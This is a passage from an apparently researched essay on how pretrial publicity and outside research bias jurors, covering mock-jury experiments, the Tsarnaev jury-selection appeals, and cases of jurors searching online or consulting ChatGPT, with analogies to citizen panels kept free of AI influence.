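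Locatelli's own experiment also found that instructions to ignore pretrial publicity can backfire. Participants read a news article and then the transcript of an assault trial. The article was either neutral or reported that the defendant had confessed, had a criminal record or had resisted arrest. Some participants received only standard jury instructions, others were also told to ignore the publicity, and a third group was given that instruction with a warning that publicity can be unreliable. Among people who had read about the confession, the strongest instruction led to higher ratings of guilt and more guilty verdicts. With the criminal record, stronger instructions weakened the combined effect of the publicity and participants' existing attitudes, so the same wording can help or harm depending on the kind of information.

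### Giving jurors a reason to distrust the source

If jurors ignore an instruction because they think the forbidden information is true and useful, giving them a reason to doubt it might help. Steven Fein and colleagues tested this in two experiments in 1997, which Sandberg and colleagues describe. In the first, participants read incriminating publicity, and some also read an article in which the defence lawyer questioned the press's motives for printing it. In the second, the defence lawyer questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing inadmissible testimony. In both, participants who were given a reason for suspicion convicted at about the same rate as those who had never seen the incriminating material.

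This is one of the few techniques that seem to have removed the bias completely. It may have worked because jurors did not have to suppress a thought or set aside a relevant fact. Jurors who suspect that a story was planted can remember it and still give it little weight. A defence lawyer could use the technique, but a judge could not, because questioning one side's motives would look partial.

Also in 1997, Kassin and Sommers compared two explanations for excluding a wiretap recording. Mock jurors ignored it more consistently when told that it was unreliable than when told that the police had obtained it illegally. An illegal recording can still be accurate, and these jurors apparently saw little reason to ignore accurate evidence. Much pretrial publicity will also be accurate. If a newspaper correctly reports a confession that the judge has excluded because of how the police obtained it,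 nobody can honestly tell jurors that the report is false.

Sandberg and colleagues combined several of these ideas in online experiments about a fatal shooting in a bar. Participants learned of the defendant's old conviction, which the judge ruled inadmissible. The full package had four parts:

- The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction.
- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
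- Participants promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- Participants gave advice to help future jurors do the same.

In the first experiment, with 322 participants, none of the four remedies made a significant difference alone, but all four together reduced convictions. In the second, with 624 participants, 37.2% of those who received the full package and the judge's instruction convicted, compared with 46.5% of those who received only the instruction. That difference was barely significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which counts a change in just the predicted direction.

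The other groups in the second experiment raise a bigger doubt. The conviction rate was 43.5% among people who never heard about the old conviction and 44.7% among those who heard about it without objection. The inadmissible evidence had hardly any effect, so there was almost no bias for the package to remove. Yet the package seems to have pushed the conviction rate below 43.5%. One possible reason is that the defence lawyer also suggested that the prosecution had raised the old conviction because its case was weak, which is an argument for acquittal as well as a reason to ignore the conviction.

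Locatelli's results are another reason for caution. The instruction that backfired after news of a confession included a warning that publicity can be unreliable. A judge's general warning may be less convincing than a lawyer's specific accusation, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Organisers of an AI-free panel might try to make members who had already discussed the question with a chatbot suspicious of it, perhaps by telling them how often chatbots mislead people. If that warning worked too well, the AI would still influence the members' conclusions, because they would turn against whatever the chatbot had recommended, including anything it had got right.

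## The Boston Marathon bombing trial: can questioning find biased jurors?

Judges who doubt that an instruction or a postponement will undo the effect of publicity can try to exclude prospective jurors it has biased, which is one of the main purposes of voir dire. This was especially difficult at the 2015 trial of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev because nearly everyone in the jury pool had followed the news about the bombing.

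In April 2013, Tsarnaev and his older brother, Tamerlan, set off two homemade bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and wounding hundreds. The brothers then killed a campus police officer, and Tamerlan died after a shootout with police. Tsarnaev admitted his guilt at his federal trial in Boston, so the jurors mainly had to decide whether to sentence him to death or to life in prison. His lawyers argued that he had fallen under his brother's influence, but the jurors chose death.

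### How the court chose the jury

Between 5 and 7 January 2015, 1,373 prospective jurors came to the courthouse and answered 100 written questions under penalty of perjury, as the appeals judge Kayatta recounts in *United States of America v. Dzhokhar A. Tsarnaev* (2024). The lawyers ruled some out on their written answers alone. Over 21 court days, the trial judge George O'Toole and the lawyers then questioned 256 of the others individually. O'Toole provisionally qualified 75 and later excused five of those for hardship. The lawyers used their peremptory challenges to reduce the remaining 70 to twelve jurors and six alternates.

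Most jurors face much less questioning than this. Locatelli notes that judges often ask a whole group general yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone has heard about the case. According to the National Association for Public Defense, the written questions in Boston covered which news sources people followed, how much news they consumed, whether they had commented on the bombings, and whether they had formed an opinion about guilt.

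About two-thirds of the pool already believed Tsarnaev was guilty, and some of them served on the jury after saying they could set that belief aside. Fewer than half of those who thought him guilty said they had also decided he should die, and none of the eventual jurors said so.

The two sides' joint draft questionnaire also asked people to list everything they had learned about the case from the media. O'Toole rejected that question as too broad and lacking in guidance, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Tsarnaev*, a summary for law students. But he let Tsarnaev's lawyers ask several prospective jurors in person what they had read, heard or seen.

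O'Toole also refused to move the trial, and the appeals court upheld that decision in 2024. Polls had found that several million people in the Boston area were open to a life sentence, and that people in western Massachusetts and even New York City knew the case about as well and held similar views. Most of the coverage was true, and the jury heard the same facts in court. Tsarnaev had written that his intended victim was America, so jurors elsewhere might also have felt attacked.

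The polls are the most persuasive of these reasons, because moving a trial helps only if people in the new place have been less affected. The Sean Bell case met that condition, since few of the Boston participants had heard of it. After a national news story like the marathon bombing, a court may not be able to find such a place.

Judges often refuse to move less famous cases too. Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it* summarises a study by Bakhshay and Haney of California death-penalty cases in which the defence had asked for a change of venue. Judges granted the request in six of 19 cases, but in none of the cases with the most negative publicity. When a judge refuses, the defendant has to rely on voir dire to keep out jurors biased by the coverage.

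### The dispute over what jurors had learned

In July 2020 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, threw out the death sentences. Judge Thompson wrote that O'Toole had accepted jurors who already thought Tsarnaev guilty, largely "because they answered 'yes'" when asked whether they could decide on the evidence (WBUR, 2020). O'Toole had not established what nine of the twelve jurors knew about the case.

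The court drew on *Patriarca*, a 1968 decision in which it had told trial judges to find out what jurors had learned from heavy publicity. It reasoned, in a passage the National Constitution Center quotes, that asking jurors only whether they have read anything that might influence them lets them "decide for themselves the ultimate question". Nobody would know if they had absorbed inaccurate or inadmissible reports.

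The government appealed, and the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* (2021) called the First Circuit's requirement inflexible and legally unfounded. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Supreme Court Reinstates Marathon Bomber's Death Sentence*, the government argued that 21 days of questioning were enough, while Tsarnaev's lawyers wanted open-ended questions about what each juror remembered hearing.

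In March 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to restore the death sentence, according to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report* (2022), a bulletin for state attorneys general. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that trial judges have broad discretion over how they question jurors, and that O'Toole had used it reasonably. An appeals court could not override that discretion by requiring "specific lines of questioning" (quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center). The judge had to make jury selection thorough enough to show whether each juror's assurances could be believed.

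Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by one colleague, went further and doubted that appeals courts have any general power to supervise trial judges in this way, according to the legal journalist Howe. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent focused on the First Circuit's other reason for overturning the sentences, which was that O'Toole had excluded evidence that Tamerlan took part in an earlier triple murder in Waltham. Breyer thought this evidence could have persuaded some jurors to spare Tamerlan's younger brother, CNN reports.

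Both sides relied on *Mu'Min v. Virginia*, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 1991. Dawud Mu'Min was serving a sentence for murder when he escaped from a prison work detail and killed a woman. Newspapers reported his earlier crime and said he had confessed to the new one. The trial judge questioned prospective jurors in groups of four. He asked whether they had heard about the case and whether they could be impartial, but refused to ask what they had heard. Eight of the twelve jurors had heard something, and none said they had formed an opinion.

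The majority accepted that asking jurors what coverage they had seen might help in choosing a jury, but held that the Constitution does not require it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote was decisive, reasoned that the trial judge already knew what the papers had printed, so he could assume a juror had read the worst of it and still decide whether to believe her claim to be impartial. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that a judge cannot assess that claim without knowing what the juror has seen or heard.

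*Mu'Min* helped Tsarnaev's lawyers because it concerned a state trial. The Supreme Court can hold state courts only to the Constitution, but it had said that federal courts have more freedom to set standards for their own voir dire. The First Circuit had used that freedom in *Patriarca*. Thomas's opinion ended that freedom, at least where an appeals court tries to require every trial judge to ask a fixed question.

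The 2022 ruling settles who decides what to ask jurors, but gives little guidance on which questions find biased ones. The First Circuit had the better argument on which questions work. If a judge knows only that a juror has seen "some coverage", there is little besides the juror's manner to assess. An open question can reveal something specific, such as a false rumour that the juror believes.

O'Toole's objection also has some merit. Nearly everyone in Boston would have listed the bombs, the manhunt and the deaths, which the defence did not dispute, and the lawyers would have had to sort through hundreds of lists to find the few that mattered. A narrower question would have been quicker but riskier, because asking a juror whether she has heard about a particular piece of excluded evidence reveals that it exists.

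### Two jurors' social media posts

On the first morning of jury selection, Juror 138 wrote on Facebook that he was at the courthouse for jury duty. One friend replied that if he was really on the jury, Tsarnaev had "no shot in hell". An hour later, O'Toole ordered everyone in the pool not to communicate about the case, mentioning Facebook by name. In the questionnaire, Juror 138 answered "N/A" when asked to describe any online comments he had made about the case.

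That afternoon Juror 138 went back to the same Facebook thread and explained how jury selection worked. He said that Tsarnaev had been about ten feet away from him, and that he couldn't say much else because it was against the rules. Another friend told him to "play the part" to get onto the jury and then send Tsarnaev to jail, where he would "be taken care of". Eighteen days later, under oath, Juror 138 told O'Toole that he hadn't talked to anybody about the case and that nobody on Facebook was commenting on the trial.

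The other disputed juror, number 286, said she had not posted about the case online. But she had shared a tweet calling Tsarnaev a "piece of garbage", according to the Defender Services Office (2023), which supports lawyers for federal defendants who cannot afford their own. Abramson (2021), a professor of law and government, notes that she became the jury's foreperson.

Tsarnaev's lawyers found the posts after the individual questioning but before the final selection. They asked O'Toole to remove both jurors or at least question them again. He refused, calling the objection late and largely speculative, although Juror 138 was in the courthouse that morning.

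The Supreme Court had not considered this issue, so the First Circuit took it up in 2024. It ruled two to one against O'Toole, as Raymond (2024) reported in *US appeals court directs probe of juror bias*. Kayatta's opinion did not treat the friends' remarks as proof of anything. People show off and joke online, and many Americans had friends who wanted Tsarnaev dead. Kayatta wrote that O'Toole could reasonably have kept Juror 138 if he had disclosed the thread.

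Kayatta was more concerned about the denial. Juror 138 might have forgotten the thread or not thought of it as being about the trial. He might also have lied to get onto the jury, which would be strong evidence of bias. Nobody had asked him, so it was unclear which was true. Kayatta held that a judge who receives a plausible claim of juror misconduct must investigate it but has wide freedom to decide how. Judge Jeffrey Howard dissented because he thought the claims were weak enough that O'Toole did not have to investigate further, according to Reuters (2024).

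The First Circuit sent the case back to O'Toole to find out whether either juror should have been removed for bias. Tsarnaev will get a new sentencing hearing only if O'Toole finds that one should have been. Either way, Tsarnaev will spend the rest of his life in prison.

Tsarnaev's lawyers then asked O'Toole to step aside because he had talked about the case in public. He declined, as Manganis (2025) reported in *Boston Bomber Judge Won't Recuse From Juror Bias Inquiry*. The First Circuit supported him on 31 July 2025. It ruled that two panel discussions and a podcast about running complex jury trials were not grounds for removal, according to WBUR's *Federal court denies Boston bomber's request for new judge* (2025). As of August 2025, O'Toole had not ruled on whether the jurors were biased.

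The delay has made his task harder. A few more questions in March 2015 might have settled why Juror 138 answered as he did. More than ten years later, the juror may have forgotten, and if he lied in 2015, he has good reason to lie again.

The lawyers could challenge these two jurors because their answers were about events that had left a record. Every juror also promised to set aside what they had heard and decide on the evidence, but there was no such record to check that promise against.

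### Does a promise of impartiality predict a verdict?

Psychologists have tested whether people's assurances of impartiality predict how they will judge a case. In 1991 Gary Moran and Brian Cutler published surveys of people eligible for jury service in places where the press had heavily covered a local prosecution, one for drug distribution and the other for the murder of a police officer. People who knew more about a case tended to think the defendant more likely to be guilty, but they were about as likely as anyone else to say they could be impartial.

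The people surveyed had not heard a trial, so they might still have set their opinions aside in court. An experiment by Norbert Kerr and colleagues, also from 1991, tested this more directly. They showed mock jurors publicity about a case, recorded them answering questions about whether they could disregard it, and then had them judge the trial. Those who said they could disregard the publicity were about as likely to convict as those who had doubts.

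Kerr and colleagues also showed the recordings to judges and lawyers and asked whom they would remove. The people they kept were no less likely to convict than those they would have removed. This is weaker evidence against real voir dire, since the professionals had to rely on other people's questioning and could not follow up on evasive answers.

If the result holds in real courts, removing everyone who admits to doubts does little good. Suppose 58 of 100 people who have seen hostile coverage would convict, compared with 42 of 100 who have not. If the people who admit to doubts are no more likely to convict than the rest, the conviction rate stays at 58% no matter how many of them the judge removes. To bring it down to 42%, the judge would have to remove about 28 people, all of whom would have convicted.

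Voir dire might also help by making the jurors who remain more careful. Dexter, Cutler and Moran tested this in 1992 with mock jurors, some of whom had read publicity about a murder case. Before seeing the trial, participants went through either brief questioning or a longer version that dealt with publicity directly. The longer questioning made people less inclined to think the defendant guilty whether or not they had read the publicity, so the gap between those who had read it and those who hadn't remained.

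That could still help a defendant, since it moved everyone towards acquittal. But it did not make people who had read the publicity judge the case like those who had not. The experiment was small, so a modest narrowing of the gap between the two groups could have gone undetected.

### Why people misjudge their own impartiality

A juror who promises to be fair is predicting how she will think. Even if publicity will colour how she interprets the testimony, she may not notice any sign of this during voir dire. Ruva (2024) reviews this research in *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* and concludes that many jurors wrongly believe they can ignore what they have read or heard.

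Ruva adds that many judges overestimate their ability to "rehabilitate" such jurors. In a typical rehabilitation, a prospective juror admits to an opinion, and the judge explains that jurors must decide on the evidence and asks whether she can do that. She says yes, which shows that she understands the duty but not that she can carry it out.

The setting also encourages prospective jurors to say they can be fair. The judge asks from the bench, often in front of other prospective jurors, so anyone who says no is publicly admitting to being unfair. When the judge questions a whole group, a person can avoid that embarrassment by saying nothing. The pressure is greater when the judge asks "Can you set aside what you have heard?", which has one obviously respectable answer, instead of an open question such as "What have you heard, and what did you make of it?"

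Some people also have reasons to mislead the court. Juror 138 wrote in his questionnaire that relatives at Thanksgiving had been jealous of his jury duty, and his Facebook friends were excited that he might get the marathon case. People who want to serve in a famous trial may play down their opinions, while those who want to go home may exaggerate theirs. A court that relies on what people say about their own fairness therefore lets in the first group and excuses the second, whatever they really think.

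### What questioning can detect

Voir dire is better at uncovering facts about jurors than at testing their promises to be impartial. Most people will say whether they know a witness, and many will admit that they have already made up their minds, as more than half the pool did in *Irvin v. Dowd*. A judge can excuse these people without a theory of unconscious bias, and a court that skipped voir dire would seat some of them.

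Questioning prospective jurors individually finds more biased jurors than questioning them as a group. Gregory Mize, a trial judge in Washington, D.C., described in 1999 how he had begun to interview every prospective juror privately, including those who had stayed silent when he questioned the group. Some of the silent ones had experiences or opinions that disqualified them, but had been too shy to raise a hand or had not realised that a question applied to them.

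Open-ended questions about what a juror has read or heard let the judge and lawyers assess her bias for themselves. If she repeats a false report as fact, or becomes angry while describing the crime, they can act on that even if she insists she is impartial. The method works less well for people who have forgotten what they read but still dislike the defendant, because they have little to report. A panel member who consulted a chatbot months ago might likewise have forgotten what it said but still be influenced by it.

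Questions about general attitudes may predict verdicts better than questions about fairness. In a 1990 study of major drug trials, Moran, Cutler and Elizabeth Loftus found that extended questioning could raise the accuracy of predictions about individual jurors' verdicts from 50%, no better than chance, to 78%. That is the best figure in favour of long voir dire, but views on drugs and drug laws may predict verdicts in drug cases better than similar attitudes would in other trials. The study shows that questioning can identify people who lean towards one side, but not that publicity caused them to.

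Checking jurors' answers against public records can catch things that questioning misses, as it did in Boston. Kayatta thought it unreasonable to expect lawyers to search the social media of more than a thousand people before questioning began, particularly when someone had written that he had not commented on the case. Searching only the 75 people who had already qualified was more practical. The search worked only because these jurors had written posts that the lawyers could find.

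Some questions can also bias a jury. In death-penalty cases, judges remove people who are unwilling to consider a death sentence. Tsarnaev unsuccessfully challenged one such removal. Bakhshay and Haney warn that the remaining jurors may be especially susceptible to pretrial publicity, which tends to be heaviest in these cases.

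## The mixed-jury experiments: does deliberation correct bias or spread it?

Even careful voir dire lets some biased people onto a jury, so courts also rely on jurors to correct one another. If a juror repeats a rumour from the news, another can object that no witness mentioned it. If two jurors lean in opposite directions, their biases may cancel out.

The U.S. Supreme Court drew on this idea in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978). A jury of five in Atlanta had convicted a cinema manager of showing an obscene film, and the justices ruled that a criminal jury needs at least six members. In an opinion joined by one colleague, Justice Harry Blackmun cited research in which groups did better than individuals because members' prejudices were "frequently counterbalanced". He thought smaller groups were less likely to overcome their members' biases.

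Biases can cancel out only if roughly equal numbers of jurors lean each way, with similar strength. Curley, Munro and Dror consider this unlikely in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (2022). It is especially unlikely after a notorious crime, because most crime coverage makes the suspect look guilty and jurors who have followed it will tend to lean the same way.

### The babysitter trial

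Most experiments on publicity and deliberation have shown every member of a jury the same kind of news story. Real juries usually combine people who followed a case with people who didn't. Christine Ruva, a psychologist at the University of South Florida, has therefore compared uniform juries with mixed juries, in which about half the members read one kind of story and half read another.

*Your bias is rubbing off on me* (Ruva and Coy, 2020) used the prosecution of Debra Cummings, a babysitter charged with murdering a nine-month-old boy. Cummings said he had fallen off a couch while she was making his lunch. The researchers divided 495 students into three groups. According to the University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt*, one group read articles against the defendant, which reported that another child had died in her care. Another read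 articles against the prosecution, which described the parents' criminal past and their lack of concern about the baby's injuries. The third read unrelated crime stories.

A week later the students watched a 21-minute edit of the real trial and gave individual verdicts. They then deliberated for 25 minutes in 96 juries of four to six people and gave individual verdicts again. Three types of jury were uniform and three were mixed, with one mixed type for each possible pair of groups. There were 16 juries of each type.

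Before deliberating, jurors favoured the side that their articles favoured. Deliberation then affected the two biases differently. The uniform juries that had read stories against the prosecution never convicted, and their members were more likely to vote not guilty after the discussion than before it. Psychologists call this group polarisation, in which discussion strengthens a view that people already share.

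Of the uniform juries that had read stories against the defendant, only 38% (about six) convicted. Their members became less likely to vote guilty after deliberating, as did mixed-jury members who had read the same stories. The unexposed jurors, who had read only unrelated stories, also moved towards acquittal, and by the end the two groups' verdicts no longer differed significantly. Ruva and Coy call this a leniency shift and suggest that discussion reminds jurors that they must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt.

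That result looks like only part of the correction courts hope for. Deliberating only with one another made jurors who had read stories against the defendant more reluctant to convict, but it did not make them see the people in the case more fairly. They ended up with more biased opinions of her credibility, and of the parents', than jurors on mixed juries.

Bias against the prosecution also spread. Unexposed jurors who deliberated with people who had read those stories gave guilt ratings that reflected the stories. Ruva and Coy suggest that the stories were persuasive because they offered another explanation for the death, that the parents were the culprits. An unexposed juror could pick up that theory in a few minutes and use it to make sense of the medical evidence.

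The university reports that 81% of these unexposed jurors voted not guilty, and that 38% of those who deliberated with readers of stories against the defendant voted guilty. It presents both figures as evidence that the exposed jurors influenced the others. But the figures are hard to interpret without the verdicts of unexposed jurors who deliberated only with one another, and Ruva and Coy found that bias spread only from jurors who had read the stories against the prosecution.

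### Opposite slants on one jury

An earlier experiment found that bias against the defendant can spread too. Ruva and Guenther (2017), in *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*, tested 648 students in 126 juries. The students watched the edited trial of a woman who was charged with murdering her husband and claimed self-defence. A week earlier, they had read stories against her, against her husband, or irrelevant to the case.

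Some unexposed jurors deliberated with jurors who had read stories against the defendant. They ended with guilt ratings close to those of the exposed jurors and higher than those of unexposed jurors who had deliberated among themselves. "They didn't correct the bias, they took it on," Ruva says in USF Sarasota-Manatee's *Bias by design*.

Juries that mixed people who had read opposite slants reached less biased decisions than juries in which everyone had read the same kind of story. Of the jurors who had read stories against the husband, 74% voted not guilty before deliberating. After deliberating, the figure was 84% on uniform juries and 64% on mixed ones.

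This supports the hope that biases can cancel out, but the jurors did not correct one another's thinking. After deliberating, those who had read different stories still interpreted the evidence differently, whichever type of jury they had sat on, and they made as many source-monitoring errors as before. The verdicts were more moderate because opposing biases offset each other, which happens only when both are present in similar strength.

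Opposite influences can also balance out within one person. In Ruva, Dickman and Mayes (2014), *Exposure to Both Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity Reduces or Eliminates Mock-Juror Bias*, participants read eight stories over 10 to 12 days. Those who read both favourable and unfavourable stories about the defendant gave verdicts much like those of people who had read neither. When the two kinds alternated, however, the most recent stories had more influence on ratings of guilt.

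Organisers of an AI-free panel would struggle to arrange such a balance. If most members who had asked a chatbot about the question had received similar answers from the same few systems, there would be no opposite bias to offset theirs.

### How bias passes from one juror to another

The simplest way for bias to spread is by changing which verdict most jurors favour before they deliberate. A psychology textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong presents 1982 results in which six-member mock juries almost always reached the verdict that most of their members had favoured at the start. If jurors exposed to pretrial publicity create that majority, the others may go along with them. Ruva and Guenther could not tell whether the unexposed jurors in their experiment had changed their minds or merely given in. A juror who gives in may later return to her own opinion, but the group's decision is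 the same in both cases.

Exposed jurors can also slant the discussion of evidence that everyone has heard. Ruva, Diaz Ortega and O'Grady (2022), in *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation*, coded what 333 jurors said in 63 deliberations. Juries that had read stories against the defendant discussed the trial evidence in a way that favoured the prosecution, while those that had read stories against the victim favoured the defence. The same slant appeared on juries with both exposed and unexposed jurors. This slant statistically accounted for the spread of bias from jurors who had read stories against the defendant to those who had read none.

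Bias in a discussion is hard to correct because jurors can introduce it without breaking a rule. Suppose a defendant sounded calm when she called the police, and one juror says this shows coldness. The juror thinks so because of an article but doesn't mention it, so the others hear an ordinary argument about the evidence. *Behind Closed Doors (2012)*, an analysis of 30 other mock-jury deliberations, also found that jurors who had read hostile publicity were more likely to discuss ambiguous facts as if they supported the prosecution.

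Exposed jurors also sometimes mention facts from the news, often because they believe they heard them in court. Ruva and colleagues found that the make-up of the jury affected neither how often jurors corrected such statements nor how well the corrections worked, even though half the members of a mixed jury never read the articles. One likely reason is that a juror who doesn't remember a piece of testimony can't be sure she didn't miss it. That was apparently a problem even after a 25-minute video, and would be worse after a trial lasting weeks.

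The 2022 study is not fully independent of the 2017 one. In the university's article, Ruva describes plans to code a random sample of the deliberations from the 126 juries, and the 63 juries appear to be that sample. Also, no jury was assigned to hold a tilted discussion, so a juror who was already winning people over might have produced both the tilt and the verdict.

Interviews with real jurors are more reassuring. Young, Cameron and Tinsley (1999), in *Juries in Criminal Trials*, interviewed 312 people who had served in 48 New Zealand trials, which included as many high-profile cases as the researchers could find. When one juror mentioned that the case had been on television, the others promptly told him they did not want to know. In three trials, jurors who tried to bring in newspaper clippings or other media reports got a similar response. The researchers found only one jury whose deliberations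 might have been influenced by publicity. Its members all knew and discussed details of the defendant's history from coverage of an earlier trial. Even then, the verdict probably depended mostly on the main prosecution witness, whom the judge also found highly credible.

These jurors had little bias to spread, however. Only 16 of the 312 said they knew details from before the trial that might have led them to prejudge it. The researchers also had to rely on jurors' own accounts of their bias, and warned that these might be unreliable.

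The interviews and the experiments conflict less than they seem to. Jurors can refuse to look at a newspaper clipping because it is obviously outside information, but they can't refuse an interpretation of the evidence on those grounds if they don't know it came from a newspaper. New Zealand's jurors were also less strict about outside material that did not come from the media. In five trials, juries made their own factual inquiries, such as visiting the crime scene, and none of them mentioned the judge's instruction against doing so.

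### Why the experiments disagree

Ruva's experiments add to an already mixed record. Curley and colleagues describe a mock murder trial, run by Taylor, in which hostile publicity raised the number of guilty votes before deliberation but made little difference after it. In an earlier study of hostile publicity by Ruva and Guenther, deliberation did not change exposed jurors' ratings of guilt. Kramer and colleagues, in their 1990 test of judges' remedies, found that deliberation strengthened the bias. De La Fuente and colleagues found a similar effect after using a questionnaire to sort people into juries that favoured the prosecution or the defence. When the evidence was ambiguous, deliberation pushed the two kinds of jury further apart.

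*Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed research comparing groups with individuals and found that neither was consistently more biased. It concluded that whether groups are more biased depends on group size, members' starting opinions, the size and type of the bias and, above all, how the group turns individual opinions into a decision.

If the side with the most votes at the start always wins, and jurors form their opinions independently, then in a close case the 16-point gap between individual jurors that the meta-analyses imply becomes a gap of about 41 points between twelve-person juries. In a weak case, where publicity raises the share of jurors who favour conviction from 10% to 20%, the bias almost disappears, because fewer than one jury in 200 would start with a majority for conviction even after the publicity.

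*Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan, 1999) tested this prediction with two versions of a legal case. Publicity biased juries more than individual jurors in the version with a moderate conviction rate, and less in the version with an extreme rate. This pattern is the best single explanation for the mixed findings. It is a problem for courts because it means deliberation removes bias mainly in cases where the bias was unlikely to change the verdict.

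Majority rule alone does not explain why Ruva and Coy's jurors became more lenient after reading stories against the defendant. The requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt probably explains part of this shift. According to the Hong Kong textbook, evenly split juries tend to acquit, other things being equal. A panel discussing a tax or a medical policy has no such rule favouring one side, so its organisers should not expect the same protection.

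The mix of jurors also matters. In 2016, Bruschke and colleagues compared juries whose members had all seen the same publicity with juries whose members had not. They found no effect of hostile publicity on convictions, and concluded that the difference in jury makeup appeared to explain their results. Experiments that use only uniform juries may therefore exaggerate the effect of publicity on ordinary juries, whose members differ in exposure.

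The results of Ruva's two main experiments still conflict on which bias spreads. Stories against the defendant influenced unexposed jurors in the wife's trial but not in the babysitter's. Perhaps a bias spreads more easily when it favors the verdict unexposed jurors are already moving toward, as the stories against the prosecution did in the babysitter case. The difference could also be due to chance. With 16 juries of each type, a single jury changes a conviction rate by about six percentage points, and in four of the six types, two to four juries failed to reach a verdict in their 25 minutes.

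### One exposed member

The organisers of an AI-free panel are more likely to overlook one or two exposed members than to overlook exposure in half the panel. According to Blackmun's opinion, if 10% of a community holds some view, about 53% of randomly chosen six-person juries will include nobody who holds it, but only 28% of twelve-person juries. By the same arithmetic, if one eligible person in ten had already discussed the panel's question with a chatbot, 47% of six-person panels and 72% of twelve-person panels would include at least one such person.

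Such a member does limited damage if they affect the result only by voting. The table applies the figures from the close case to a jury of six, in which each unexposed member starts with a 42% chance of favouring conviction and each exposed member starts with a 58% chance.

| Exposed members out of six | Chance of starting with a majority for conviction |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| One | 25% |
| Three | 34% |
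| Six | 50% |

On a jury of twelve, one exposed member raises the chance only from about 20% to 22%. A larger panel is more likely to include an exposed member but less likely to change its decision because of that person's vote.

The calculation leaves out persuasion, which could matter much more. Suppose the exposed member's arguments moved the other five halfway towards her position, giving each a 50% chance of favouring conviction. The chance of a majority for conviction would then be 37%, which is higher than the chance with three exposed members who persuade nobody.

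Whether one person could do that probably depends on what she brings to the deliberation. Someone alone with an unpopular conclusion tends to give way. Blackmun cited research showing that people in a minority hold out more often when at least one other person supports them. Some do hold out alone, though. Scoop's *Research into juries shows reform needed* reports that researchers who interviewed New Zealand jurors blamed some deadlocked juries on a single prejudiced or irrational "rogue juror". Such a member would be outvoted on a panel that decides by majority.

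Someone who brings a new argument or a striking fact is better placed to persuade the others, especially if they already half agree. A single juror who had read the theory that the baby's parents were to blame would have been enough to make it available to the whole jury. A panel member who repeats a chatbot's answer, as one prospective juror did, could likewise give the whole group its best argument.

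None of Ruva's experiments tested a lone exposed juror. In every mixed jury, about half the members had read one kind of story and half the other, which Ruva and Coy list as a limitation because real juries may have a different balance. The experiments show that bias can pass from exposed to unexposed people in a short discussion, but not how much would pass from one person to five or eleven others, or how much more would pass over several days than in 25 minutes.

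## Jurors with phones and chatbots: what happens when outside research is banned

In June 2026 a court in Paulding County, Georgia, began choosing a jury to try Lacy Boles for the 2019 murder of her husband, Daniel Akers. On the second day, the court clerk told Judge Dean Bucci that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared what they found with others in the pool. Bucci held that person in contempt of court, released the rest of the pool and postponed the trial until November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026).

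A new jury heard opening statements on 11 November. Boles had told the police that Akers shot himself, and her lawyer now argued that the gun went off as she tried to stop him, according to WSB-TV's *911 call, McDonald’s bag and a Swiffer* (2026). On 24 November the jury acquitted her of malice murder but convicted her of aggravated assault and of felony murder, which does not require intent to kill. The trial lasted seven days, according to WSB-TV's *Woman who reported husband’s suicide convicted of his murder* (2026).

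Because the breach came before any witness had testified, the court lost only two days of jury selection, though Akers's family had to wait another five months for a trial that the pandemic had already delayed. Court TV reported neither the juror's penalty nor what ChatGPT had said. Appeals courts can also overturn punishments imposed at this stage. The legal news service Law360 reports that Georgia's Court of Appeals reversed a contempt finding against another prospective juror, who had discussed a criminal case with others in the pool.

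### How courts find out

Judges have dealt with jurors who search the internet for well over a decade. Usually they find out because the juror tells somebody.

Theodora Dallas, a psychology lecturer, served on a jury at Luton Crown Court in England in July 2011. The defendant was accused of helping to torture a man. The judge let the jury hear about his previous conviction for assault, but not that he had also been charged with rape over the same incident and acquitted. Dallas found the rape allegation in a local newspaper's online article and told the other jurors about it during deliberations.

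One of them told her to shut up and later reported her to an usher, according to the High Court's *Attorney General v Dallas* (2012). The judge questioned the foreman, who confirmed the report but was reluctant to give details. The judge then discharged the jury. At the retrial that October, the victim had to give evidence for another full day, and the new jury convicted the defendant.

Dallas told the High Court that she had looked up the word "grievous", then searched for crime in Luton, and had come across the article by chance. The judges did not believe her. They held that she had harmed the trial even before she told anyone what she had found, because the information might affect her own vote. The court would probably never have known about her research if she had kept quiet. The judges sentenced her to six months in prison, of which she would serve three.

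In the 2022 trial of Bruce Lehrmann in Canberra, Australia, court staff discovered a juror's outside research by accident. Lehrmann, a former political staffer, denied raping a colleague, Brittany Higgins, in Parliament House. The trial had lasted 12 days, and the jury had been deliberating for more than five days. SBS's *Trial aborted* describes how a sheriff's officer knocked a juror's folder onto the floor during routine tidying and saw part of the title page of a research paper about sexual assault.

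Chief Justice Lucy McCallum had told the jurors at least 17 times not to seek outside information, according to The Conversation's *Lehrmann trial aborted after juror accessed own information*. The juror suggested that nobody had relied on the paper, but McCallum was sceptical and discharged the whole jury. The paper discussed why some complaints are false and why people disbelieve true ones, so she thought it could have swayed the jury either way, according to LSJ, a journal for New South Wales lawyers. Officers then found that the juror had two more papers on the subject. McCallum scheduled a retrial for February 2023, but prosecutors dropped the case in December 2022 because of the risk to Higgins's health.

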